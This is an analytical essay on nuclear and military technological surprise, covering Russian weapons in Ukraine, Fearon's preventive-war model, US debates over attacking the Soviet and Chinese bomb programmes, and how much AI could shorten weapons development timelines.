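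Russia's defence ministry admitted that aircraft had caught fire at two bases and called the attack terrorism. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said the aircraft were damaged, not destroyed, and that Russia would repair them. On the night of 5 June Russia launched more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine. The ministry called this retaliation, but Russia had launched similar attacks before, so it is unclear how much of this attack was a response. Russia also moved bombers to more distant bases.

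Under principles that President Putin had approved seven months earlier, Russia could consider using nuclear weapons after an attack on important military sites that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. The drones did not come close to disrupting it, because bombers carry the smallest share of Russia's deployed strategic warheads and the attack did not touch its land-based missiles or submarines. Ukraine was also trying to stop conventional air raids and could not have followed the attack with a nuclear strike.

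For these reasons, the case is only modest evidence that nuclear powers will tolerate conventional attacks on their nuclear forces. If the United States had destroyed the same aircraft, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether American missiles were about to follow. The attack is stronger evidence that nuclear forces are vulnerable to conventional weapons. Russia had more than three years of war to protect its bombers but left many in the open.

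### Four new weapons in Ukraine

Russia introduced several precision weapons during the war, including the four that Tracy found commentators came to treat as normal. The table compares what officials and analysts, mainly in NATO countries, expected of each weapon with what they observed.

| Weapon | Expectation before use | Reported performance | Later description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal, a hypersonic missile launched from aircraft | No defence could stop it | Ukraine succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to intercept it | An update of an older missile |
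| Tsirkon, a hypersonic cruise missile | Harder to stop than Kinzhal | Ukraine intercepted slightly more than a third by the end of 2024 | Not a "game-changing super weapon" |
| Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile | Few people expected it at all | Limited damage to a factory in Dnipro in November 2024 | Old technology in a new arrangement |
| UMPK, a kit that turns old bombs into glide bombs | Crude, and a sign that Russia was short of missiles | Very hard to intercept, and a help to Russian advances | A step in the evolution of air war |

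General Mark Milley, who compared China's hypersonic test to Sputnik, had also said of hypersonic weapons that "there is no defense". After Russia first fired Kinzhals in March 2022, he saw no "game-changing effects". In May 2023 Ukraine shot down a Kinzhal with an American Patriot system, using a type of interceptor from the late 1990s. People came to take the UMPK more seriously, however. It can glide about 70 kilometres, so aircraft can release it beyond the reach of many Ukrainian defences, and Russia ordered more than 70,000 for 2025.

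Tracy chose the four weapons because they were long-range precision weapons that Russia first used in this war, not because they had disappointed, and they include a success as well as failures. Four cases are enough to refute the idea that a much-feared new weapon must transform war, or that a crude one can be ignored, but too few to show how often feared weapons disappoint or crude ones matter. The cases are also not independent, because the same two armies fought throughout, Kinzhal and Tsirkon raised the same fears, and many of the interception figures come from Ukraine. Tracy left out small drones because they carry much less explosive, although they arguably changed the fighting more than any of the four.

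The evidence that people came to see the weapons as normal is mostly statements by officials and analysts. During the war, Western governments had a reason to play down Russian weapons, and Russia had a reason to exaggerate them. The judgement on Oreshnik is based on a single strike.

The use of these missiles with conventional warheads also cannot settle what they would add to a nuclear force. If a defence stops a third of the missiles fired at it, and each interception is independent, the chance that at least one of four gets through is nearly 99 per cent. A single conventional warhead might damage one more power station, while a nuclear warhead would be enough to destroy a city, although Russia's older missiles could already do that.

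## How long the advantages lasted and whether they tempted anyone to attack

Ukraine used an existing interceptor to shoot down a Kinzhal only fourteen months after Russia first used the missile in the war. Other new weapons have given their owners an advantage for years. A government with such an advantage may want to use it before it disappears, and a government about to fall behind may want to attack before its rival's weapon is ready. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union and China for such reasons, but no president ordered an attack.

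### Measuring a window of advantage

The window of advantage is the time between one side fielding a new weapon and the other fielding an adequate answer. Suppose that the innovator needs T years to develop and field the weapon, that the rival notices the project after D years, and that the rival then needs R years to answer it. The length of the window is

W = D + R − T

If T is 8, D is 4 and R is 6, the weapon enters service in year 8 and the rival's countermeasure in year 10, so the advantage lasts two years. If the innovator hides the project until year 7, the advantage lasts five years. If the rival notices in year 4 but finds a countermeasure that takes only three years, the countermeasure is ready in year 7 and W is −1. The innovator never has an advantage when W is zero or less.

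MIRVs fit the formula quite well. The Pentagon decided to develop them in late 1964 and fielded them in 1970, so T was between five and six years. The Soviet Union fielded its own in 1974, nearly ten years after the American decision. That interval is D plus R, so the window was about four years. D and R are harder to separate because Soviet officials learned about the American programme gradually.

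The table gives the main dates for the five episodes and, for comparison, for the American monopoly of atomic weapons after 1945.

| Episode | First warning | First test | First service | Rival's answer | Length of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic monopoly | Before July 1945, through Soviet intelligence | July 1945 | August 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years (disputed) |
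| Sputnik | December 1955 | October 1957 | No weapon | Explorer I, January 1958 | 4 months in space, no military advantage |
| Missile gap | December 1957, in a mistaken estimate | August 1957 | 4 Soviet launchers by mid-1960 | American ICBMs, from 1959 | No Soviet advantage |
| MIRVs | 1969 at the latest | Before November 1969 | 1970 | Soviet MIRVs, 1974 | 4 years (disputed) |
| SDI | March 1983 | June 1984, one interceptor | Never | Soviet programmes from 1985, mostly on paper | No advantage |
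| Precision-guided munitions | Late 1970s at the latest | Early 1980s, for sensors and missiles together | 1991, on a large scale | Chinese and Russian weapons, by about 2014 | More than 20 years (disputed) |

Only MIRVs and precision-guided munitions gave the owner of the feared weapon a clear military lead.

The disputed figures depend on what counts as an adequate answer. The Soviet test in 1949 ended the American atomic monopoly but did not give Moscow a force that could devastate the United States. In April 1950 the government official Paul Nitze wrote *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper for President Truman. He judged that the United States still had a marked superiority in atomic weapons and that the situation might become disastrous in 1954. By that measure the American advantage lasted about nine years, rather than the four years of the monopoly.

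How long the American lead in MIRVs lasted also depends on what counts as an adequate answer. The Soviet Union had MIRVs in 1974, four years after the United States, but its missiles did not become as accurate as American analysts had feared until 1988. If an adequate answer means an equal ability to destroy silos, the lead lasted much longer than four years. If it means enough warheads to retaliate after an attack, the Soviet Union may never have been without one.

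Both the start and the end of the American advantage in precision-guided munitions are open to argument. Laser-guided bombs were already successful in Vietnam in 1972, long before the Gulf War. Less than three years after that war, Russia began relying more on nuclear weapons as a partial response, but matching American conventional weapons took far longer. By 2014, when Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel began looking for a new technological lead, rivals had built defences and long-range weapons to keep American forces at a distance. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, writes that these had "levelled the playing field considerably".

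Brow, a US Air Force intelligence officer, compared early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft to learn why some advantages last longer than others. He considered the political rivalry, each side's scientific and industrial resources, and how well the innovator kept its secrets and fitted the technology into its forces and strategy. Stealth gave the longest advantage. But the United States developed stealth aircraft to fight the Soviet Union and then used them mainly against much weaker countries, beginning with Iraq, which could not have built an equivalent. The long lead in precision-guided munitions has a similar explanation. The Soviet Union, the rival most likely to compete, collapsed in the year of the Gulf War, and Russia was too poor to compete for many years afterwards.

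### Why a shift in power can lead to war

A government launches a preventive attack because it expects the balance of power to shift against it, and a pre-emptive attack because an enemy strike seems imminent. A rival may want to attack preventively before the window of advantage opens, while the new weapon is still in development. Once the window is open, the innovator may want to do so before the rival can match or counter the weapon.

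War is destructive for both sides, so two governments that agree about who would probably win should prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail to reach one. Governments may misjudge each other because they conceal or exaggerate their strength, as Khrushchev did. But Fearon showed that a preventive war can happen even if both sides know each other's strength and intentions perfectly. The rising state can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but no higher authority can enforce the promise, so the declining state has no reason to believe it.

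In Fearon's model, two states divide something whose full value is 1 in each period, say a year. The rising state has a probability p₁ of winning a war this year and a higher probability p₂ in every later year. A war costs the declining state c, and whoever wins keeps everything from then on. Both states value next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's. The declining state does better by attacking at once if

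δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The condition applies as long as p₂ + c(1 − δ) is at most 1, because the rising state cannot demand more than all of what is in dispute.

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase from 0.2 to 0.6, δ is 0.9 and war costs the declining state 3. The left side is 0.34 and the right side is 0.03, so the declining state attacks. Holding the whole prize for ever is worth 10. The declining state has an 80 per cent chance of winning it now, so attacking is worth 8 − 3 = 5. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this year. From next year the rising state will demand nine-tenths of the prize, leaving the declining state a tenth, which is worth 0.9 in total. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9.

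Both states would prefer a permanent division of 60 to 40 to war this year. The division would be worth 6 to the declining state and 4 to the rising state, which could expect no more than 2 from war this year. But the rising state would break the agreement next year, when it could get 90 per cent by threatening to fight. The declining state attacks this year to avoid having to accept those terms, even if it does not expect an invasion.

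Whether the declining state attacks depends on the size of the shift and the cost of war. If the rising state's chance of winning increases only from 0.2 to 0.22, the left side of the condition is slightly negative, and the declining state would not attack even if war cost it nothing. In the main example, if war cost the declining state more than 7, it would rather give up the whole prize after the first year than fight. Nuclear retaliation would cost most countries far more than they could gain from any dispute, so in the model the temptation to attack is greatest before the rival can retaliate.

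The model simplifies a good deal by letting the rising state make every demand and leaving the declining state only the choice to accept or fight. Real governments can also build more weapons, find allies or threaten to fight later. Fearon adds that preventive motives usually combine with other causes. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, but they seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. MIRVs increased the danger of pre-emptive war, in which Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to AI.

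Fearon assumed that both sides could see the shift in power coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come from decisions to invest in weapons, which a government can try to hide. If the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war deters the government from making it, and there is peace. If it might go unnoticed, the government may try to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a weapon is being developed.

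An extension of Fearon's example shows how little suspicion this may take. If the other state is not arming, its chance of winning stays at 0.2 and waiting is worth up to 5.5 to the threatened state. If it is arming, waiting is worth at most 1.9. Attacking is worth 5 in either case, so the threatened state does better by attacking once it sees more than about a 14 per cent chance that the other is arming. The figure depends entirely on the invented numbers, but it shows why a government might start a war over a weapon that probably does not exist. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which followed a mistaken intelligence estimate, fits this pattern.

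The missile gap could have had the same result, but instead of attacking, the United States built more missiles, which is one of the choices the model leaves out.

### American debates about the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

After 1945 the United States had a lead that it expected to lose. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in discussions of how to deal with an enemy that might one day attack the country from the air with atomic weapons. Striking first went against a powerful American ideal, so leaders who favoured it were often cryptic, which makes it hard to tell from the written record how much support the idea had.

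In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly favoured going to war for the sake of peace, and the government quickly disowned his remarks. The historian Marc Trachtenberg used the phrase "wasting asset" in the title of his study of American strategy between 1949 and 1954. The phrase fits the American nuclear advantage well, since each year gave the Soviet Union time to build more bombs.

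The American lead in atomic weapons was less useful than it looked. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear programme, describes a committee that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up in 1948 to judge how effective an atomic air offensive would be. In May 1949, three months before the first Soviet test, the committee reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Planners used that assumption in their next emergency war plan, so the United States was planning for a long war while it was still the only country with atomic bombs.

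Nitze considered preventive war in *NSC 68* as one of four courses, alongside continuing current policy, withdrawing into isolation and rapidly building up Western strength. Supporters of preventive war argued that the Soviet Union was in effect already at war with the West, and that democracies might not be able to mobilise their resources without the pressure of an actual war. Nitze called the second point "a powerful argument in the light of history".

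He rejected war mainly because he expected it to fail. The United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow, but he did not think this would make the Soviet government surrender, and Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. The United States would then face a long war that would ruin much of Western Europe, the region it most wanted to protect. He also thought responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" to Americans. Many people in allied countries would doubt that the war was just, and creating a stable order afterwards would be difficult.

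Nitze had no reason to play down the Soviet danger. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said the purpose of Nitze's paper was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government into responding. The paper's rejection of preventive war is more convincing because it also described the Soviet threat in very alarming terms. But if a Soviet attack was on its way or about to begin, Nitze wanted the United States to strike before it landed, if possible.

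Under Fearon's condition, the large shift in power that Nitze expected favoured an early attack. But he thought an attack was unlikely to bring an early victory and would have very high costs. He also preferred a rapid build-up, an option that Fearon's model omits. It would delay the dangerous year beyond 1954 without a war and weaken the reason to attack by reducing the expected shift.

### The debate over China's bomb, 1963–64

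China was a weaker target, with no nuclear weapons and no forces that could reach the United States. In January 1963, McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the CIA that Kennedy feared a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what Kennedy's officials considered. William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities.

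Documents show that these discussions went beyond talk, contrary to Bundy's claim in 1988. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a nuclear test ban, from propaganda, sabotage and a blockade to conventional air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, writing as acting chairman, considered open military force unrealistic. China might break any agreement it signed under pressure, and an American attack without Soviet support could lead to retaliation and a wider war.

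The administration therefore tried to win Soviet support. In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev showed no interest and told Harriman that China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons.

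Officials then considered using forces from Taiwan, whose government still hoped to return to the mainland. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to Baotou, a nuclear site deep inside China, without being shot down. He did not want another operation like the Bay of Pigs, which he thought had relied more on hope than on a realistic assessment. The two governments agreed to form a group to study such raids.

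Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, questioned whether the danger justified any of this. In a study he had condensed by October 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. The United States could destroy targets in China and China could not do the same in return, so Chinese leaders would probably remain cautious. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the study also recognised that the bomb had "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack. In Fearon's terms, Johnson thought the shift in power would be too small to justify a war.

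In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on possible forms of attack. An open American air attack would need many flights. The United States had no suitable agents in China for sabotage, and Taiwan could not mount an air raid without American help that would be hard to disguise. A team of about 100 men from Taiwan could badly damage one site but not completely destroy it, and simultaneous raids on several sites would be difficult to organise.

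Johnson estimated that even a successful attack would add only four or five years to the time China needed to develop the weapon, one of the terms in the formula for the window. China would probably start again underground and with stronger air defences, making its progress harder to see and a second attack harder to carry out. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. Johnson thought the risks outweighed the advantages, although destroying the Chinese programme would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb and might also influence Japan.

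He was right to worry that American intelligence might have missed important targets. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and wrongly believed that Baotou contained a reactor to produce it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson's study described as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete. The plant had produced its first satisfactory material in January 1964. On 26 August the intelligence agencies forecast that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, but China tested one on 16 October. A commando raid on Baotou in the autumn of 1964 might have damaged the programme, but it would have come too late to prevent the test.

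Burr and Richelson conclude that Kennedy's successor, President Lyndon Johnson, tacitly decided to accept the Chinese bomb. He was campaigning for election and wanted to avoid a direct confrontation. After the test, officials continued to discuss using force, but the most senior ones considered it only as a response to major Chinese aggression.

The case partly supports Debs and Monteiro. As they would expect, American officials considered an attack while knowing little about the programme. But those officials had known since at least December 1960 that China was developing nuclear weapons, and the danger of a preventive attack did not persuade Chinese leaders to stop. Chinese leaders may have doubted that the United States would attack, or wanted the bomb partly because they feared it would. Mao Zedong had authorised the programme in January 1955, during a military confrontation with the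 United States over islands near Taiwan.

### Explaining the restraint

Second-strike forces are the simplest explanation for why no one attacked in the later episodes. American missile submarines and, on Podvig's figures, many Soviet missiles in silos would have survived a first strike. No lead in accuracy or missile defence came close to removing the danger of retaliation. Horowitz similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear systems.

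This explanation does not work for the two cases in which American officials are known to have discussed a preventive attack in some detail. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons until August 1949 and China had none until October 1964, so neither could have answered an attack before then with a nuclear strike. But the Soviet Union could have retaliated by occupying Western Europe, and China by attacking Taiwan.

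Autumn 1961 falls between the early and late cases. US intelligence agencies had just cut their estimate of the Soviet ICBM force but expected it to grow quickly, so a president who wanted to use a temporary advantage would have had an unusually good opportunity. But the Soviet Union also had many shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, and could have destroyed allied cities with them even if an American attack had prevented retaliation against American cities.

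Doubt about success explains more of the early restraint. The Joint Chiefs' committee doubted in 1949 that bombing would defeat the Soviet Union, and Johnson doubted in 1964 that an attack would destroy China's programme for good. Later experience supports this caution, since American planners in 1991 did not know about all of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons sites. But Bundy was still attracted to action against China after Johnson's studies, and the Joint Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack because a conventional one would be difficult.

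It is harder to judge how much moral objections mattered. Nitze made them prominent in his argument, and the government disowned Matthews when he spoke in favour of war. Kennedy's remark about an anonymous aircraft suggests that he worried less about the attack itself than about who would get the blame. An attack also had some public support. In the autumn of 1963 the columnist Stewart Alsop argued in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the United States should destroy the Chinese facilities and could easily do it.

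The risks to alliances were more concrete. If the United States had started a preventive war against the Soviet Union, the Soviets would probably have occupied the countries that Washington had promised to defend. In the Chinese case, Johnson expected critics abroad to accuse Washington of risking a war, and some to accuse it of racism for singling out China. Such consequences can deter even an attacker that is confident of destroying its targets.

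The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe. That fits the record of restraint but does not show which explanation for it is right, since a president could reach this view because of the risk of retaliation, doubtful intelligence or danger to allies. The paper also argues against the current administration's nuclear policy, and its reading of the record supports that argument.

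Luck may matter as well, though more for accidental war than for a deliberate preventive attack. In 1983, the year Reagan announced SDI, a Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the system. War would not have been certain, because Petrov could not order a launch himself and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and they already feared an American first strike.

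The relative importance of these explanations probably changed over time. Before the mid-1960s, doubt about success and the danger to allies were the main restraints. Later, second-strike forces made the other considerations less important, because even a well-planned attack would have been disastrous for the attacker.

### The limits of five cases

Five peaceful outcomes are weak evidence that technological surprises are safe. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been as high as 20 per cent in each episode, and the chances were independent, all five would still have ended peacefully about a third of the time. Adding the atomic monopoly and China's bomb would reduce this only to about a fifth.

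The episodes are not independent either. Sputnik and the missile gap both came from the same Soviet rocket, and Soviet leaders judged SDI partly by what American missiles with MIRVs could do to their silos. Almost all the evidence comes from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, two large countries that were far apart and had no direct territorial dispute. India and Pakistan have less warning time, smaller arsenals and a disputed border, so American and Soviet restraint does not show that Indian and Pakistani leaders would behave the same way.

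The five episodes are also famous because they caused alarm, so the list leaves out new weapons that a rival failed to notice and fears that soon passed. It is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often technological surprises occur, how long the average advantage lasts or how often an advantage leads to a crisis. Cases chosen another way can end differently. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons at either time.

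Scholars disagree about how much history can teach here. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, describes a tension between historians, who stress uncertainty and context, and the policymakers and social scientists who want general lessons from them. In *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), he argues that the leading theories and histories have both failed to explain important American decisions about nuclear weapons. Gartzke (1999) goes further, arguing in *War Is in the Error Term* that nobody can predict whether two particular states will go to war, because the outcome usually depends on things that neither researchers nor the governments can observe beforehand. Fearon's condition can identify circumstances in which an attack is more tempting, but if Gartzke is right, it cannot show how close any one crisis came to war.

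The documents also do not show how close anyone came to ordering an attack. Officials may discuss an attack long before they would order one, and a leader who is about to order one may avoid putting it in writing. Burr and Richelson found no details of what the American and Taiwanese planning group did after September 1963. When they published their article in 2000, most of Johnson's study of an attack on China was still secret.

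## Which stages of weapons development AI can shorten

How long a lead in weapons lasts depends partly on how quickly each side can develop new ones. The Pentagon's largest programmes average just over 12 years from their start to the first usable capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The 43 programmes that had reached this point took 11 years on average, and 17 that had not yet reached it were expected to take more than 12. GAO thinks the average will probably rise, because it leaves out six programmes that have yet to set a new date. AI has already sped up some of the science that weapons designers use. There is much less evidence that it shortens testing, production and crew training after a weapon has been designed.

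### The two clocks

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that defence planning has relied on a country's weapons development keeping pace with advances in science and technology, which give its adversaries new options. The US Navy, for example, expects its new Columbia-class missile submarines to serve until the 2080s, so it has to judge how good submarine detection will be by then. Generous and colleagues expect AI to speed up science and technology so much that weapons development falls behind.

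Two of their examples show how slow the first clock is. Even modest changes to an existing warhead, made through life-extension programmes, typically take ten years. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020, and they expect it to be finished in 2031. More recent estimates are earlier. GAO reports an estimated delivery in March 2029 and a first operational capability in October 2030. A Navy admiral quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) expects delivery in 2028, in line with the shipbuilders' recovery plan, but the programme office will not adopt an earlier date until the shipbuilders show consistent improvement. Even if the plan succeeds, construction will have taken about eight years, not counting the design work before it.

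Generous and colleagues illustrate how fast the second clock can run by imagining an analyst in 2010 or 2015 who had to forecast scientific progress from past rates.

| Field | Earlier rate of progress | Result with AI | When the earlier rate would have produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from 14 to 32 per cent between 1994 and 2016 | Predictions almost as good as laboratory measurements | The 2070s |
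| Weather simulation | Computing speed doubled every 18 months | A model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional ones | 2045 |
| Materials | About 2,500 new stable structures a year | Nearly 400,000 new structures | After more than a century |

The arithmetic is correct. Protein accuracy was improving by about 0.8 percentage points a year, and at that rate would have reached 80 per cent in the mid-2070s. A 45,000-fold speed-up is between 15 and 16 doublings, or about 23 years of progress, and 400,000 structures at 2,500 a year would take 160 years. But some of the three results are closer than others to something a military could use.

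The protein result is the strongest, because researchers tested the predictions against measured structures that the predictors had not seen. A predicted structure still gives a drug developer only a starting point. The weather model learned from decades of records, and forecasters can compare each new forecast with the real weather within days. Weapons designers often have much less data. The United States stopped nuclear explosive testing in 1992, so its designers cannot check a faster warhead simulation against new explosions.

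The materials result is the furthest from a finished product. Calculations predict that the 400,000 structures are stable compounds, and when the study appeared in *Nature* in 2023, other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, about one in 500. To use one in a missile or a tank, engineers would have to check that it has useful properties, learn to produce it in quantity and show that parts made from it last.

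Generous and colleagues concede that they know of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They add that other countries would keep such a breakthrough secret, so the lack of public news should not reassure anyone. The warning is fair, but the US Air Force used similar reasoning in 1960 to keep believing in Soviet missile sites that nobody could find. Generous and colleagues also have an interest in the matter, since they propose a large AI computing centre for the national laboratories.

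They say less about how long an adversary would need to turn a discovery into a weapon. Pruet was also the lead author of an OpenAI paper on AI and international security, summarised by Laird (2026) in *AI and International Security*. In one of its scenarios, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so by 2040 scientists know how to do things nobody had expected before the end of the century. Laird notes that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough of this kind. If one came, a rival navy would still have to build the sensors, place them across large areas of ocean and train people to use them. The rival's engineers and shipyards would also move more slowly than the research, so a new threat would most outpace the defender's response where the rival could exploit a discovery without building much.

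### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

If AI makes a share f of a programme's schedule s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the programme takes

1 − f + f/s

of its original time. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Suppose a 12-year programme includes four years of design, so f is one-third. If AI makes design ten times faster, those four years shrink to about five months, but the programme still takes 8.4 years. If design took no time at all, the programme would take eight.

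| Share of a 12-year programme that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 10 years | 8.4 years | 8 years |
| One-half | 9 years | 6.6 years | 6 years |
| Nine-tenths | 6.6 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |

Doubling the speed of nine-tenths of a weapon's development saves more time than making a third of it instantaneous. A large speedup in one stage is therefore a poor guide to how much sooner the weapon will be ready.

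Better design work can also save time in later stages, which the formula misses because it assumes that the stages follow one another and that a change in one does not affect the others. The US Navy cut its Constellation-class frigate programme from 20 ships to two in November 2025 after years of unstable design, and GAO had earlier advised it to consider finishing the design before building the second ship. If AI helped engineers settle a design sooner and with fewer mistakes, it might save months in the shipyard as well. But if designs arrive faster than test ranges and factories can handle them, they will wait longer to be tested and built.

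### Concept and design

In the concept stage, officials and scientists decide what to build and whether it is possible. AI could help by connecting ideas from different fields. Generous and colleagues cite a study of how contacts between researchers affect discovery. It found that when the people who understood different parts of an important materials innovation were several contacts apart, discovery was more than 50 per cent slower on average, and in some cases came more than a decade later. An AI system with knowledge of both fields might make the connection sooner, but the study did not show this.

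They also compare the cost of new code-breaking ideas from human experts and from AI agents. If six experts each earn $20,000 a month and together produce one promising idea a year, each idea costs roughly a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so it would be worth making even if its chance of success were about one three-millionth of the human team's.

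This reasoning works when an answer is easy to check. Anyone can check a claimed factorization of a large number by multiplying the factors together. Generous and colleagues put new ways of identifying undersea vehicles in the same class, which is harder to accept because someone eventually has to test the method at sea.

Many delays in the concept stage have little to do with a shortage of ideas. The US Navy's next attack submarine, the SSN(X), is one of the few weapons programmes with a full plan for using modern digital design tools. The Navy meant to start buying it in 2035 but moved the date to 2040 to save money. That five-year delay is longer than the 3.6 years that tenfold faster design saved in the example above. In a separate report of June 2026, GAO criticised a budget process that makes the Pentagon secure long-term money for weapons before it knows what the military will need.

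The best public evidence that AI can shorten the design of military hardware comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains and produces American nuclear warheads. In June 2026 the agency announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its laboratories had designed with AI and supercomputers and then 3D-printed (NNSA 2026). The agency said the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop "than traditional manufacturing". An aircraft dropped it from 32,000 feet in two successful tests that May.

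Aires Tide shows that AI can contribute to hardware that flies. But the figures are NNSA's own, and the announcement gave neither a start date nor the time each stage took. It also did not separate the effect of AI from that of 3D printing, which can save a lot of time by itself. The vehicle is meant to measure the conditions a weapon would meet in flight. Williams (2026), the agency's head, acknowledges in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the vehicle is not a weapon and that warheads still take years to develop.

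The design tools took time to prepare as well. Williams writes that an industry team spent most of a year installing its AI model on a secure computer at Los Alamos. Later projects can reuse the installation, so the delay is partly a one-off, but the laboratories will want newer models. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, Williams told an industry meeting that the government could no longer take five to seven years to buy such technology. In another NNSA announcement, he promised that new supercomputers would help cut discovery time "from months to minutes". The machines had not yet arrived, so this was a hope, and it covered only discovery.

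Most American weapons programmes are not ready to use AI this way. An AI design tool needs good data, and one source is a digital twin, a virtual copy of a weapon that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. GAO found that only four of 48 programmes had developed or planned a complete digital twin that met its standards, and that those four were still working out how to do it. Officials from other programmes told the auditors that digital twins required expensive software and scarce specialists, and that contractors might own the data. Engineers also cannot easily share data between classified networks.

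Some programmes would benefit greatly from faster design. The US Navy's new ocean surveillance ship has two hulls, and small changes in weight affect how it sits in the water. By January 2026 its builder had completed only about 20 per cent of the design work that the contract requires before construction can start, and the Navy's expected delivery date for the first ship had slipped four years, to July 2031. The time lost in design may be a large share of the total, so f could be well above one-third for this ship.

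### Prototypes and tests

A prototype shows whether the parts of a design work together. The Pentagon already has a faster route for building prototypes and fielding weapons, meant to take no more than five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025 started with technology that was not ready. The effort to put new commercial engines on the B-52 bomber began on this route, and the re-engined bomber is now due to enter initial service 14 years after the start. The F-15EX, an updated version of a 1970s fighter, started with mature technology and reached full production within five years, largely because engineers had finished much of the work long before.

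AI may help engineers choose which prototypes are worth building. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports that NNSA plans to combine older efforts into a "rapid and advanced capabilities" programme for designing, prototyping and demonstrating new systems. This plan is not yet evidence that development takes less time.

Simulations can replace some tests, and AI can make simulations faster. So far the Pentagon relies mostly on physical tests. At least 30 of 41 programmes had tested or planned to test a complete physical prototype in realistic conditions, while only four of 48 had started or planned an equivalent all-digital test. Physical tests can reveal faults that a simulation misses because its makers didn't know to include them.

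Some tests also take a fixed amount of time or depend on scarce equipment. The maker of new American navigation satellites found problems with amplifiers it had built when it shook them to imitate the stress of a launch. It turned to a subcontractor for the part, which delayed two satellites by an average of six months. With enough data, AI might have predicted the fault, but engineers would still have had to shake the replacement amplifiers. The Navy will not declare a new landing craft operational until crews complete 19 trial missions, and faster computers would not shorten those voyages.

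Waiting for a test can take longer than the test. Williams complains that the nuclear laboratories depend on the armed services' crowded test schedules. Conventional test vehicles cost $1 million to $2 million each, and he thinks building them in-house could cut the cost of each flight test by perhaps 90% and give the laboratories more freedom to choose dates. If so, Aires Tide could save more time by shortening the wait for tests than by speeding up design. The gain might still be modest for a whole warhead programme. If a ten-year life extension included one year of making test vehicles, and that work went seven times faster, the programme would still take about 9.1 years.

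### Production, fielding and training

A finished weapon design still needs a factory to build it. In testimony to Congress in April, Williams (2026) said that NNSA's production system lacked "both the capability and capacity" to meet expanded needs in time. He blamed decades of underinvestment after the Cold War. Although he was asking Congress for money at the time, his statement is hard to reconcile with his agency's claims about speed. 3D printing may help with some parts, but it cannot by itself replace every specialised facility that warheads require.

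Submarine construction has similar limits. American shipyards were building Virginia-class attack submarines at about one a year in 2025, half the Navy's goal, although the design had been in production for years. Both boats delivered that year were more than three years late. GAO attributes the delays to late supplies and a shortage of experienced workers. AI might help managers predict which parts will arrive late, but workers still have to make the parts and weld the hull.

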